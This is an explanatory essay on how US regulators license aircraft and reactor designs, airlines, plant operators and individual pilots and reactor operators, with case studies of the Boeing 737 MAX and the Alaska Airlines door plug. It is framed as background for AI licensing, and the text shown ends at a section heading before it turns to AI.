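# Licensing People, Organizations and Products in Nuclear Power and Aviation, and What It Implies for AI

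## What is licensed in nuclear power and aviation, and who holds each license

Governments license nuclear power and commercial aviation in three layers, covering products, organizations and individual workers. A US airline may not carry passengers unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the aircraft's design, the particular aircraft, the airline, the pilots and the people who sign for its maintenance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues fewer documents for a US power reactor, but it also approves the plant, assesses the company that runs it and licenses the people who operate its controls.

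Some lawmakers and researchers have proposed a license for developing the most capable AI models. The license could apply to the people who build a model, to their company or to the model itself. Nuclear power and aviation have decades of experience with licensing people, companies and products.

### What counts as a license

A license is a permission that the state requires before an activity and can suspend or withdraw. Aviation law usually calls it a certificate. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption*, the main list of things American aviation law forbids, bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate, running an air carrier without an operating certificate, or working as an airman (the statutory word for pilots, mechanics and some others with safety duties) without an airman certificate. It also forbids violating the terms of a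 certificate. Under the Code's *Criminal penalty for pilots operating in air transportation without an airman's certificate*, a pilot who knowingly and willfully does this risks up to three years in prison, and so does anyone who knowingly employs that pilot. The Code's section on suspension and revocation covers every kind of certificate the FAA issues for safety, from those for aircraft designs to those for individual airmen.

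Registration records who owns an aircraft and which country is responsible for it. It resembles a license in that an aircraft needs a certificate of registration, the government can revoke the certificate, and under the U.S. Code (2011) knowingly flying an unregistered aircraft can be a crime even outside airline service. But the owner of a registered aircraft still may not fly it until the FAA has also found it airworthy.

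The airline trade association IATA runs a widely used safety audit, which ends in a report. An airline that fails the audit can lose its IATA membership but keep its government certificate. Voluntary accreditation is a standing approval from a private body, such as the accreditation US nuclear plants seek for their training programs through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry organization. Losing it would hurt a plant's reputation and probably bring inspectors, but would not by itself make running the reactor illegal. Regulators sometimes give private judgments official weight, which blurs the boundary between private approval and licensing. The NRC, for example, has accepted accredited training as part of an operator's application.

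### One airline flight

For an airplane to fly scheduled routes for a US airline, the company that designed it must first have obtained a type certificate, which approves the design. The engines have separate type certificates, as do any propellers. The factory built the airplane under a production certificate, which lets a manufacturer build copies of an approved design. Each individual airplane also has its own airworthiness certificate and registration.

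The airline holds an air carrier operating certificate, which the FAA issues under the U.S. Code when it finds after investigation that the company has the right equipment and can operate safely. The U.S. Code's *Requirement for a certificate* also requires the airline to have a second certificate, from the Department of Transportation, before it may sell air transportation. The airport has an operating certificate too.

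Both pilots hold pilot certificates, with a rating for this type of airplane, and medical certificates. The dispatcher who planned the flight with the captain holds an airman certificate, and the flight attendants hold certificates of demonstrated proficiency. If the airplane had work done overnight, someone with a mechanic certificate may have released it, or the airline may have sent the job to a repair station, a company that maintains aircraft for others and needs an air agency certificate. The U.S. Code's *Safety Regulation* empowers the FAA to issue eight kinds of certificate, and this departure can depend on all of them except the one for air navigation facilities.

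These approvals overlap on purpose. An airline that employs a mechanic or pilot without the right certificate breaks the law along with the employee, so the airline has to make sure its staff are properly certificated even when no FAA inspector is present.

### One reactor shift

A night shift at a US nuclear plant needs far fewer licensing documents. The main one is the operating license, which allows a named company to run a named reactor. That company is called the licensee and is responsible for the plant. (The NRC's rules on operators instead use "licensee" for the individual and "facility licensee" for the company.) Some newer plants have a combined license, which covers both construction and operation.

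A reactor's operating license covers both the plant and the company. It caps the reactor's power, authorizes possession of the nuclear fuel and attaches the technical specifications, the detailed limits within which the plant must run. Before issuing it, the NRC makes findings about the plant and about the company's technical competence. In aviation, aircraft and airlines are approved separately. An airline can sell an airplane and keep its operating certificate, and the sale doesn't affect the airplane's design approval, but a utility that sells a reactor needs the NRC's consent to transfer the license. The FAA can ground a design, a single airplane or an airline and leave the rest alone, while an NRC order suspending an operating license stops the company and the reactor together. The NRC can also act more narrowly by changing the license's conditions.

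A reactor design can receive its own approval, called a standard design certification, but this is optional, whereas an airliner must have a type certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the NRC's newest set of reactor rules, known as Part 53, defines facility licenses to include construction permits, operating licenses, combined licenses and manufacturing licenses, among others, but not design certifications. A design certification saves later applicants from repeating a review, but an applicant can instead ask for a "custom" combined license that refers to no approved standard design.

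In the control room, a senior operator directs the shift and operators work the controls, each with an individual license from the NRC. *Operators' Licenses* (1987), in the Code of Federal Regulations as of July 2026, limits each license to one facility. The license expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves the company or the company decides the operator no longer needs it. A pilot who changes airlines, by contrast, keeps the certificate. The nuclear rule also ties individual licensing closely to the "controls", meaning equipment that directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power level. Trainees may operate them under supervision without a license, and so may workers who load or unload fuel.

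The NRC does not license or individually examine the technicians who repair a nuclear plant's emergency generators. The company answers for their work through its training and quality programs. A certificated aircraft mechanic who signs for a comparable repair puts a personal certificate at risk, although not everyone who works on aircraft holds one. Unlicensed nuclear workers and suppliers who knowingly provide goods or services to a plant may individually face NRC enforcement under Part 53, but the NRC has no maintenance license to revoke.

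Part 53 also contains a borderline case, the generally licensed reactor operator. A general license is a permission that a rule grants to everyone who meets its conditions, without an individual application. The company trains and tests these operators and, under the Code of Federal Regulations, reports their names to the NRC each year. For the regulator, this is close to registration, though the rule counts it as a license. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes the posts as supplementary, not expected to play a significant safety role, and open only at plants whose technology can limit an accident largely on its own. Part 53 took effect on April 29, 2026, but applicants can still use the older rules, Parts 50 and 52.

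Those older rules are changing too. Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed changes to almost every stage of a plant's life, including longer license renewals. gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reported a September NRC proposal that would loosen how plants license control-room staff. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the two final rules as due on February 26 and March 31, 2027. The first major reactor rule finalized under the order, in October 2026, is narrower. It lets applicants reuse evidence from federal demonstration reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. None of these changes removes a layer of licensing, but the terms of an operator's license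 could change by spring 2027.

| Layer | Nuclear license | Aviation license | Holder | What the regulator can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product: design | Standard design certification (optional; an approval, not a license in NRC terms) | Type certificate | Reactor designer; aircraft, engine or propeller designer | NRC: the certification, by a new rule. FAA: the type certificate, which can ground the whole type |
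| Product: manufacture | Manufacturing license (for factory-built reactors) | Production certificate | Manufacturer | Permission to go on producing |
| Product: single unit | Operating or combined license | Airworthiness certificate | Licensee; aircraft owner | NRC: permission to run the reactor. FAA: permission to fly that aircraft |
| Organization: operator | The same operating or combined license | Air carrier operating certificate | Licensee; airline | NRC: the same license. FAA: the airline's right to operate |
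| Organization: maintenance | No separate license | Air agency certificate | Repair station | FAA: the right to maintain aircraft for others |
| Person: at the controls | Operator or senior operator license | Pilot certificate | Individual | Permission to operate the reactor or fly |
| Person: maintenance | None | Mechanic certificate | Individual | FAA: the right to sign for work as a mechanic |

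The founding laws explain part of this pattern. Aviation law began with aircraft and airmen and added other license holders over time. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 had the Secretary of Commerce register aircraft, rate their airworthiness and examine airmen, who from the start included people in charge of repairs. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 added operating certificates for American airlines. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires certificates for aircraft and licenses for crews on international flights. It also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for national aviation licenses. Today's American prohibitions descend from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, and Congress later extended them to airports (1970) and design organizations (2003), according to the U.S. Code's notes. Nuclear law began with the facility. The Atomic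 Energy Act of 1954 bars anyone from running a reactor without a license (section 101), provides for commercial licenses (section 103) and has a separate section for the individuals who operate the plant (section 107), but none for those who repair it. The Atomic Energy Commission issued these licenses until the NRC took over in 1975.

### Safety load, and how layers fail together

Counting certificates does not show which ones prevent accidents. A licensing layer's safety load is how much accident risk would rise if that layer were removed and the others stayed the same. Neither regulator uses the term, and estimating safety load requires accident records and comparisons between licensing schemes. An example with invented numbers can illustrate a consequence of this definition that is easy to miss.

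Suppose an accident happens only when a dangerous error gets past two layers, such as the company's checks and the operator's own competence, and each layer catches 90 percent of errors. If the layers fail independently, 10 errors in 1,000 get past both. Removing either layer would let 100 through, so each has a safety load of 90. If half of each layer's misses instead come from a shared cause, such as managers who rush everybody, about 53 errors get past both layers, and removing one adds only about 47. If every miss is shared, 100 errors get past both layers and removing one adds none. Each layer then has a safety load of zero, even though removing both would let all 1,000 through.

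A low safety load can therefore mean either that a layer does nothing or that another layer catches the same errors. Someone who mistakes the second case for the first could abolish both layers.

Nuclear engineers call protection by layers that fail separately "defense in depth". Part 53 defines it as two or more independent and redundant layers, arranged so that "no single layer of defense, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The rule covers barriers, equipment and procedures at a plant, but the same reasoning applies to licenses, because a backup is useful when it is independent of what it backs up. A pilot can notice a fault on the ground that a mechanic missed, and an airliner is designed to keep flying after one engine fails.

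The licenses are less independent than the table suggests. A reactor operator's license is personal, but the company certifies the applicant's training and medical fitness. It may also write and grade the written examination, although the NRC must approve the questions first. A company that has grown careless about its plant may well be careless about its trainees too, which would weaken the organization and person layers at the same time.

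The regulator is another shared cause of failure, because in each industry one agency oversees nearly every layer. A distracted or captured FAA could approve a bad design and a bad airline in the same year. Congress has guarded against one form of capture by barring companies with a design, production or airline certificate from knowingly being represented before the FAA by anyone who inspected their operations, or oversaw those inspections, in the previous two years. The restriction, which is in the U.S. Code, once covered only flight operations inspectors and their supervisors, but in 2020 Congress extended it to FAA staff who certify designs.

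## Approving the product: designs, production and individual units

The FAA approves an airliner's design first, then the factory and then each finished airplane, under rules that begin with *§ 21.1 Applicability and definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The NRC makes similar checks on reactors but can make them in a different order, and most of today's American plants went through the whole sequence individually.

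### From a design to an airworthy airplane

Certification begins with agreeing which rules apply. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, and the FAA designates the airworthiness standards the design must meet, normally those in force on the date of the application. These standards make up the certification basis. Existing standards don't always fit a new design, so eCFR's *Subpart B Type Certificates* provides for special conditions, which are extra requirements the FAA writes for a novel feature. The FAA and the manufacturer use issue papers to work through hard questions and record how they negotiated and settled them. FAA's *Order 8110.112* (2010) requires FAA project teams to use these papers for significant technical, regulatory and administrative issues, partly to keep the agency's position consistent across projects.

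The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance for each requirement, such as a test, a calculation or a comparison with a design the FAA has already approved. For example, an airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the highest load expected in service, and manufacturers often demonstrate this by bending a full-size wing. But testing can't show that systems such as flight controls are safe enough, because their most serious failures are too rare to appear in a practical amount of testing.

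For those systems, engineers first judge how bad a failure would be, which determines how unlikely it must be. Under FAA guidance, a "catastrophic" failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A "major" failure, which adds to the crew's workload but leaves them able to cope, may occur about once in 100,000 hours. If 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year, a once-in-a-billion failure would occur about every 330 years across the fleet, and a once-in-100,000 failure about 30 times a year. A carefully engineered system can therefore still be unsafe if engineers put a failure in the wrong category.

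FAA pilots and engineers review the results and fly the airplane themselves. If they are satisfied, the agency issues the type certificate, with a data sheet that records the design's limits. FAA staff still follow FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2005) for this process. A revision, FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), mostly updated office names and formatting.

Type certification is good at catching designs that fall short of a known standard, but much weaker against hazards that nobody thought to write a standard for. eCFR's *Part 21* still opens with a special regulation on fuel tank safety, which applies to companies already holding type certificates for jet and turboprop transport airplanes. Those airplanes had met the standards of their day, but in 1996 fuel vapor exploded in a tank on TWA flight 800 and killed 230 people. The FAA adopted the regulation in 2001.

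A type certificate also gives no assurance about any particular airplane. For a production certificate, the FAA examines the factory's quality system, including how the company controls its suppliers, inspects parts and records work. This review can reveal that a factory has no reliable way to build a design consistently, but it can't predict whether a crew will later skip a sound procedure.

The airworthiness certificate covers the finished airplane, which must match the approved design and be in a condition for safe operation. Under Part 21, a new airplane from a certificated factory is entitled to the certificate without further proof, although the FAA may inspect it first. An inspector at delivery can find a missing placard or a leaking line, but not a defect behind a closed cabin wall, so for hidden work this third approval adds little to the factory's own assurance.

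### Three routes for a reactor

The oldest route, Part 50, dates from 1956. A company first applies for a construction permit, and the NRC reviews the site and a preliminary design. Once the design is final and the plant is nearly built, the company applies for an operating license. Companies still use this route. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC, DOE update MOU* reports that the NRC recently issued a construction permit for four small reactors that Dow plans to build at Seadrift, Texas. Dow will need a further approval before it can run them.

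The second step gives the NRC power over construction quality, but using it is expensive. In 1982, the agency stopped safety-related work at the Zimmer plant in Ohio because of poor quality control. Two years later, with the plant about 97 percent complete, the owners gave up on nuclear power there and converted it to burn coal. The regulator knows that an owner who learns of a design problem this late has already spent most of the money.

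Part 52, created in 1989, moves design questions to the start of the process. Before construction begins, a utility obtains a combined license, which gives it conditional permission to operate the plant and can refer to a design the NRC has already certified. The license lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with acceptance criteria, and the utility may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets all the criteria.

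Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia took this route with a certified Westinghouse design. In 2021, NRC inspectors at Unit 3 found that workers had run cables for redundant safety equipment too close together, so one fire or fault might have disabled both sets. The design was sound on this point, so only an inspection of the built plant could have found the problem. The NRC cleared the unit to load fuel in August 2022.

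The new Part 53 offers both licensing sequences and mainly changes the evidence applicants must provide. The NRC (2026) says the old Part 50 standards assumed light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, so companies using other technologies had to request exemptions. Part 53 instead sets safety criteria that any technology can try to meet.

Applicants show that they meet those criteria largely through probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often chains of failures would lead to harm. This method mostly supplements other evidence under the older rules, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear*, but under Part 53 it becomes central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and to planning for emergencies. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, expects the NRC to demand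 more rigorous analysis in return for the flexibility. The change also makes reviewers' work harder, because they can check a prescribed wall thickness against a drawing but must question a risk model's assumptions, including those about what people will do.

Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official, expects Part 53 to allow design approvals in 18 months or less and to cut application costs by at least half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). These figures are the agency's hopes for its own rule. The NRC may also change the older routes. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* reports that the agency's July 2026 proposal contains 17 measures. One would redefine "construction", which would affect how much a company may build before it has a permit.

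### Approving a design once or approving every unit

The case for approving a design once depends mainly on how many copies will be built. If a review costs $100 million and the company builds two reactors, the review costs $50 million per reactor. Spread over 5,000 airplanes, the same review costs $20,000 per airplane. A deep design review also becomes more valuable as the number of copies grows, because an undetected design error does more damage.

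Reactors have gained less from this because utilities have built few copies of any one design and sites differ. eCFR's *Part 53* (2026) distinguishes "site parameters", the conditions a standard design assumes, from "site characteristics", the conditions at a real location. Even if a design is suited to moderate earthquakes, someone still has to check the ground under the plant. Airliners also operate in different conditions, but the manufacturer can define one range of temperatures, runways and altitudes for the whole fleet.

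Approvals also differ in how long they last. The NRC extended reactor design certifications from 15 years to 40, including those already in effect, and reported that none of the public comments gave it reason to change the rule (NRC, 2025). The longer term gives designers more time to find customers and lets utilities rely on an older review. An aircraft type certificate does not expire. Because these approvals last so long, regulators in both industries depend on other ways to deal with what they learn afterward.

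The NRC now wants to license very small reactors in large numbers. Its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a Part 57 that would let a company submit the final design and complete operating programs together, for a single safety review. For later copies of an approved design, a general license would allow some construction before the NRC issues the construction permit. The agency thinks it could issue operating licenses within 6 to 12 months if applications are complete and companies build on time. Executive Order 14300 set a deadline of November 23, 2026, for the final rule.

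This would bring reactors closer to the aviation model, where the regulator examines the first unit closely and then relies on the manufacturer. A manufacturing license is similar to a production certificate, and doesn't cover installing or running the reactors. If the NRC spends less time on each unit, the manufacturer will have to use its quality system to catch more of the kinds of errors that inspectors caught at Vogtle.

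### Relying on someone else's findings

A regulator can also save effort by accepting work that others have done. The Departments of Energy and Defense may authorize certain research, demonstration and military reactors without an NRC license. The NRC's October 2026 rule lets a company seeking a commercial license cite such an authorization as evidence that its safety features work. The rule took effect on November 25, according to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*. The applicant must still show how the earlier findings satisfy NRC regulations and must address any change in the design, hazards, site or safety assumptions.

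In April, the NRC (2026) proposed prior authorization, together with successful testing, as a third way to prove a design, alongside the two existing ones. The final rule moved it to a separate paragraph, as a way to meet the existing requirement. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC revised the text in response to commenters who feared lower standards.

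Opponents also objected that the military may classify its data and that the other departments accept different levels of risk. *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* (Camacho, 2025) reported that some scientists and former regulators had raised similar concerns a year earlier, when the NRC agreed to focus on new risks in reactors that the Energy Department had already approved. The NRC answers that the rule does not delegate any of its functions and that it will still review every application independently.

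That answer looks right as a description of the law. But the NRC also said in April that it did not expect to repeat earlier technical reviews of the same issues, so its reviewers need to know the earlier work well enough to notice what it left out. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had been losing its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that guidance the NRC issued on November 23 points applicants to the requirements they still have to meet, but the guidance is voluntary.

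The FAA goes further and relies on the company it regulates. Under delegation, a manufacturer's own employees make findings on the FAA's behalf, for example that a test report proves a part meets the rules. The FAA once appointed these employees individually, but large manufacturers now run an authorized unit inside the company under an organization designation authorization.

The FAA could not certify airliners nearly as fast without private designees. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that designees performed more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities. Much of that work is routine, and the manufacturer's engineers often know more about it than anyone in government. Delegation lets the FAA reserve its own specialists for whatever is new or dangerous.

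The FAA has to know which parts are new or dangerous, and it learns this largely from the manufacturer. The employees who make the findings also depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion. The Boeing 737 MAX exposed both problems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design, by amending the existing type certificate. Its larger engines sat further forward than the old ones and tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers, when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS read the wing's angle from one sensor at a time, although the airplane had two.

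Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers and limited each movement of the tail surface to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. That classification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, which the rules would have prohibited if Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic.

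The assumption about pilots rested on weak evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore did not face the false stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that a failed sensor would also produce. A House committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in an early simulator session and judged the result catastrophic.

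On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not overcome it. MCAS on both airplanes matched the approved design. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing's certification unit, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control function, to independently assess Boeing's proposals. The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the 2016 change to MCAS. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change,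 but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots would need did not.

This makes it hard to say how much delegation contributed to the failure. An FAA engineer working from the earlier description of MCAS might also have approved it, and the training decision went wrong even though the FAA had not delegated it. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for that decision. More FAA reviewers would have helped only if they had also received the right information. Still, delegation made it less likely that anyone outside Boeing would connect the separate facts and recognize the problem.

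The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, kept delegation but tightened it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must review assumptions about human behavior before it delegates findings that depend on them. It must also approve the individual members of a company's certification unit, and it can penalize managers who interfere with them. These provisions closely address what went wrong with MCAS, but they still depend on the manufacturer recognizing which information is critical.

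### The Alaska Airlines door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Everyone survived, and eight people suffered minor injuries.

The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that a supplier's crew could repair damaged rivets nearby, and someone had closed it again without the bolts. The quality system that had earned Boeing its production certificate required workers to record the removal, and that record would have triggered an inspection. Nobody created the record, so nobody did the inspection.

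In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and also faulted the FAA's oversight of the company. The design was sound in that the bolts would have held the door plug, but the airplane had made more than 100 flights without them, and the crew had no warning. The NTSB also urged the FAA to require a design improvement once Boeing had one ready, so design faults and production faults are less distinct than the separate certificates suggest.

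Ending delegation would not have prevented this accident. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, so it approved this airplane itself. By the time it did, a cabin panel covered the empty bolt holes.

The FAA grounded 171 similar airplanes and released them one by one after inspection. It also refused to let Boeing expand 737 MAX production, which held the company to 38 airplanes a month. In October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production lines, it raised the limit to 42. At the time, Boeing planned to seek approval for 47 a month during 2026.

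The FAA returned certification authority to Boeing in steps. It renewed the company's authorization for three years from June 2025, and in late September it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. Earlier that month, the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, according to the FAA, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the company's certification unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

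## Licensing the company that operates it

An airplane can fly for 25 years or more after it leaves the factory, and its safety throughout depends on the airline that inspects, repairs and crews it. The FAA therefore examines an airline before it carries passengers and keeps examining it afterward. The NRC does the same with the company that runs a reactor. Both agencies check who is in charge and whether the company can find and fix its own mistakes.

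### How an airline gets its certificate

FAA's *Introduction to Certification* divides the review into five phases with three gates. The first phase is mostly preparation. In the second, the airline submits its manuals, aircraft leases, outsourcing contracts and managers' résumés. Its managers must then show at a formal meeting that they know how their airline's system works, according to FAA's *Parts 121 and 135 Certification* (2018). An applicant that bought its manuals from a consultant and never read them would probably struggle at this meeting. The airline must also provide a balance sheet and estimate the cash it will need for its first six months.

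In the third phase, inspectors review the airline on paper, comparing each of its processes with the regulations and FAA guidance. The FAA's *Completing the Certification Process* says that the agency wants applicants to have procedures that can manage hazards, and that it does not expect an absence of hazards, which would be impractical in aviation.

In the fourth phase, the airline has to make those procedures work. Its staff talk through invented scenarios with the FAA team and, where the rules require it, demonstrate an emergency evacuation and a ditching. The airline then conducts proving flights. eCFR's *Aircraft proving tests* normally requires at least 50 hours for each type of airplane and each kind of operation, or 100 hours if the type is new to that kind of service. The FAA may reduce the requirement, but at least 10 hours must be flown at night. The airline may carry cargo on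 these flights but no paying passengers.

Fifty hours of proving flights is not much, since an airline with ten airplanes could fly more than that on its first full day of service. The flights can show that dispatchers, crews and mechanics can work together, but not how the company will behave when it is short of money or spare parts.

In the fifth phase, the FAA issues the certificate, which contains little beyond the airline's name, base, number and starting date. Under the airline rules in the eCFR, a second document, the operations specifications, lists the routes, the regular airports and every airplane by serial number, and sets the time limits for overhauls and inspections. The airline may not use an airplane or airport that isn't listed. The FAA can change the specifications against the airline's wishes, usually with at least 30 days' notice but immediately in an emergency.

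The certificate does not expire, but the FAA may inspect the airline at any time or place and may suspend one that refuses to produce its records. An airline that stops scheduled flying for more than 30 days must notify the FAA before resuming and make itself available for a full reexamination.

### Required managers and safety management systems

The same rules require an airline to fill five full-time posts or their equivalents. The director of operations and the chief pilot must hold airline transport pilot certificates, the highest grade, and normally need three years' experience as captains. The director of maintenance and the chief inspector must be certificated mechanics with several years' experience on comparable aircraft. The director of safety must be qualified by training, experience and expertise, but the rules specify no certificate or number of years. This lets airlines hire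 good people from outside flying and maintenance, but it also means that the manager who oversees safety across the whole company faces the least specific requirements.

Airlines must also run a safety management system, a company-wide method for finding and controlling hazards. The FAA first adopted this requirement in 2015. eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* gives the system four parts:

- **Safety policy** sets objectives, assigns responsibilities and names an accountable executive, who must control the money and staff for the airline's operations.
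- **Safety risk management** applies before a change. An airline planning to serve an airport with a short, often icy runway would identify the hazards, choose controls such as a lower weight limit, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Safety assurance** checks whether those controls work, through audits, investigations and a confidential system for employees' reports.
- **Safety promotion** covers training and communication.

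Requiring an accountable executive is probably the most useful of these ideas. A safety director can recommend grounding ten airplanes, but someone else usually decides whether the airline can afford it. The rule makes the person who controls the budget answer for safety too. Charter and commuter operators have until May 28, 2027, to comply, as do manufacturers that already held both design and production certificates when the rule changed in 2024. Those manufacturers must also send the FAA a summary of their employees' confidential reports every six months. Airlines don't have to do this, so the FAA has to ask them for the information.

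### What the NRC requires of a licensee

The NRC judges an applicant's technical competence by reviewing its organization, experience and staffing. The financial test depends on how the company earns its money. A utility that recovers its costs through regulated electricity prices doesn't have to prove that it can pay for operating the plant to get an operating license, because the NRC assumes that price regulators will let it charge enough to do so safely. Other applicants must estimate their operating costs for the first five years and show where the money will come from.

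These findings describe the company when it gets the license. Its continuing duty comes largely from Appendix B to Part 50, which sets out 18 quality-assurance criteria covering everything from design and purchasing to audits. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), carrying out the quality program is a condition of the operating license. CustomsMobile's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* reproduces the current text, which the NRC amended in March 2026. Under Criterion I, the company may delegate the work to contractors but remains responsible for it. The people who check quality must also have enough independence from cost and schedule, and direct access to senior managers. Criterion X prohibits people from inspecting their own work.

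Criterion XVI, on corrective action, matters most from day to day. It requires the company to identify and correct problems promptly. When a problem is significant, the company must also find the cause, keep it from happening again, record it and report it to management. Suppose a pump fails a routine test because of a worn bearing. Replacing the bearing corrects the failure. If the plant would need that pump in an accident, however, the failure may count as significant, and the company would then have to find out why the bearing wore. If the cause was the wrong grease and the company only replaced the bearing, pumps would go on failing, possibly several at once.

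But the criterion doesn't define "promptly" as a number of days, and the company is the first to judge which problems are significant. Inspectors therefore have to check the plant's list of problems for any that the company has put off or played down. The NRC also applies the criterion to suppliers. Its *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections of Westinghouse and Energy Steel among those that led to corrective-action findings in 2024.

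### Resident inspectors and the oversight process

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at operating plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two to a site. They have offices at the plant, attend its meetings and can walk into the control room unannounced. To keep inspectors from becoming too friendly with plant staff, the NRC has generally limited them to seven years at one plant.

Since 2000, the NRC has combined what its inspectors find with performance indicators, which are statistics the plants report themselves. One indicator counts unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, and a plant with more than three leaves the normal range. Each inspection finding and indicator receives a color: green, white, yellow or red. For many findings, the color depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of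 less than one in a million, and red means more than one in 10,000. A table called the action matrix then sets the NRC's response. In simplified form:

| Plant's results | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections; the company fixes its own problems |
| One or two white | An extra inspection of the company's explanation and repairs |
| Usually three white in one area, or one yellow | A deeper inspection of causes, including those shared between problems |
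| Several yellow, one red, or a long decline | A large team inspection that includes safety culture; possible orders |
| Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

The matrix makes it harder for a regional office to go easy on a company it likes, and it lets a company see how the regulator would respond to another white finding. Its weakness is that the early steps depend on problems that someone has already found and measured. A company can lose its experienced engineers, or teach its staff to keep quiet about problems, well before either affects its color ratings.

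Much of this may change. Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to revise the oversight process and reduce unnecessary burdens. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) lists quality assurance among the subjects of the NRC's July proposal. In February, Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reported that the agency also planned to put licensing and inspection staff in the same divisions. This may help inspectors learn more about a new plant, but the same managers would have to meet the order's 18-month limit on new-reactor licensing decisions while supervising people whose findings could cause delay.

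### The industry's own reviews

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching people work. INPO then grades the plant and presents the results to the company's chief executive. It doesn't publish the grades, but other chief executives hear them, which puts pressure on those whose plants rank low.

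Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor INPO grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires INPO membership and considers those grades when it sets premiums. The NRC requires each licensee to carry property insurance to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged reactor. A company that left INPO would therefore risk losing coverage its license requires.

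INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO's influence rests partly on the NRC's power to punish. Peach Bottom supports his argument, since INPO's criticism led to the executives' departure only after the NRC had closed the plant.

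INPO's secrecy helps people speak frankly, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the grades are fair. The NRC thinks well enough of INPO's methods to borrow them. Campbell reported that in March 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, committed to applying the principles of an INPO document on organizational culture inside the agency.

### Why license the company at all

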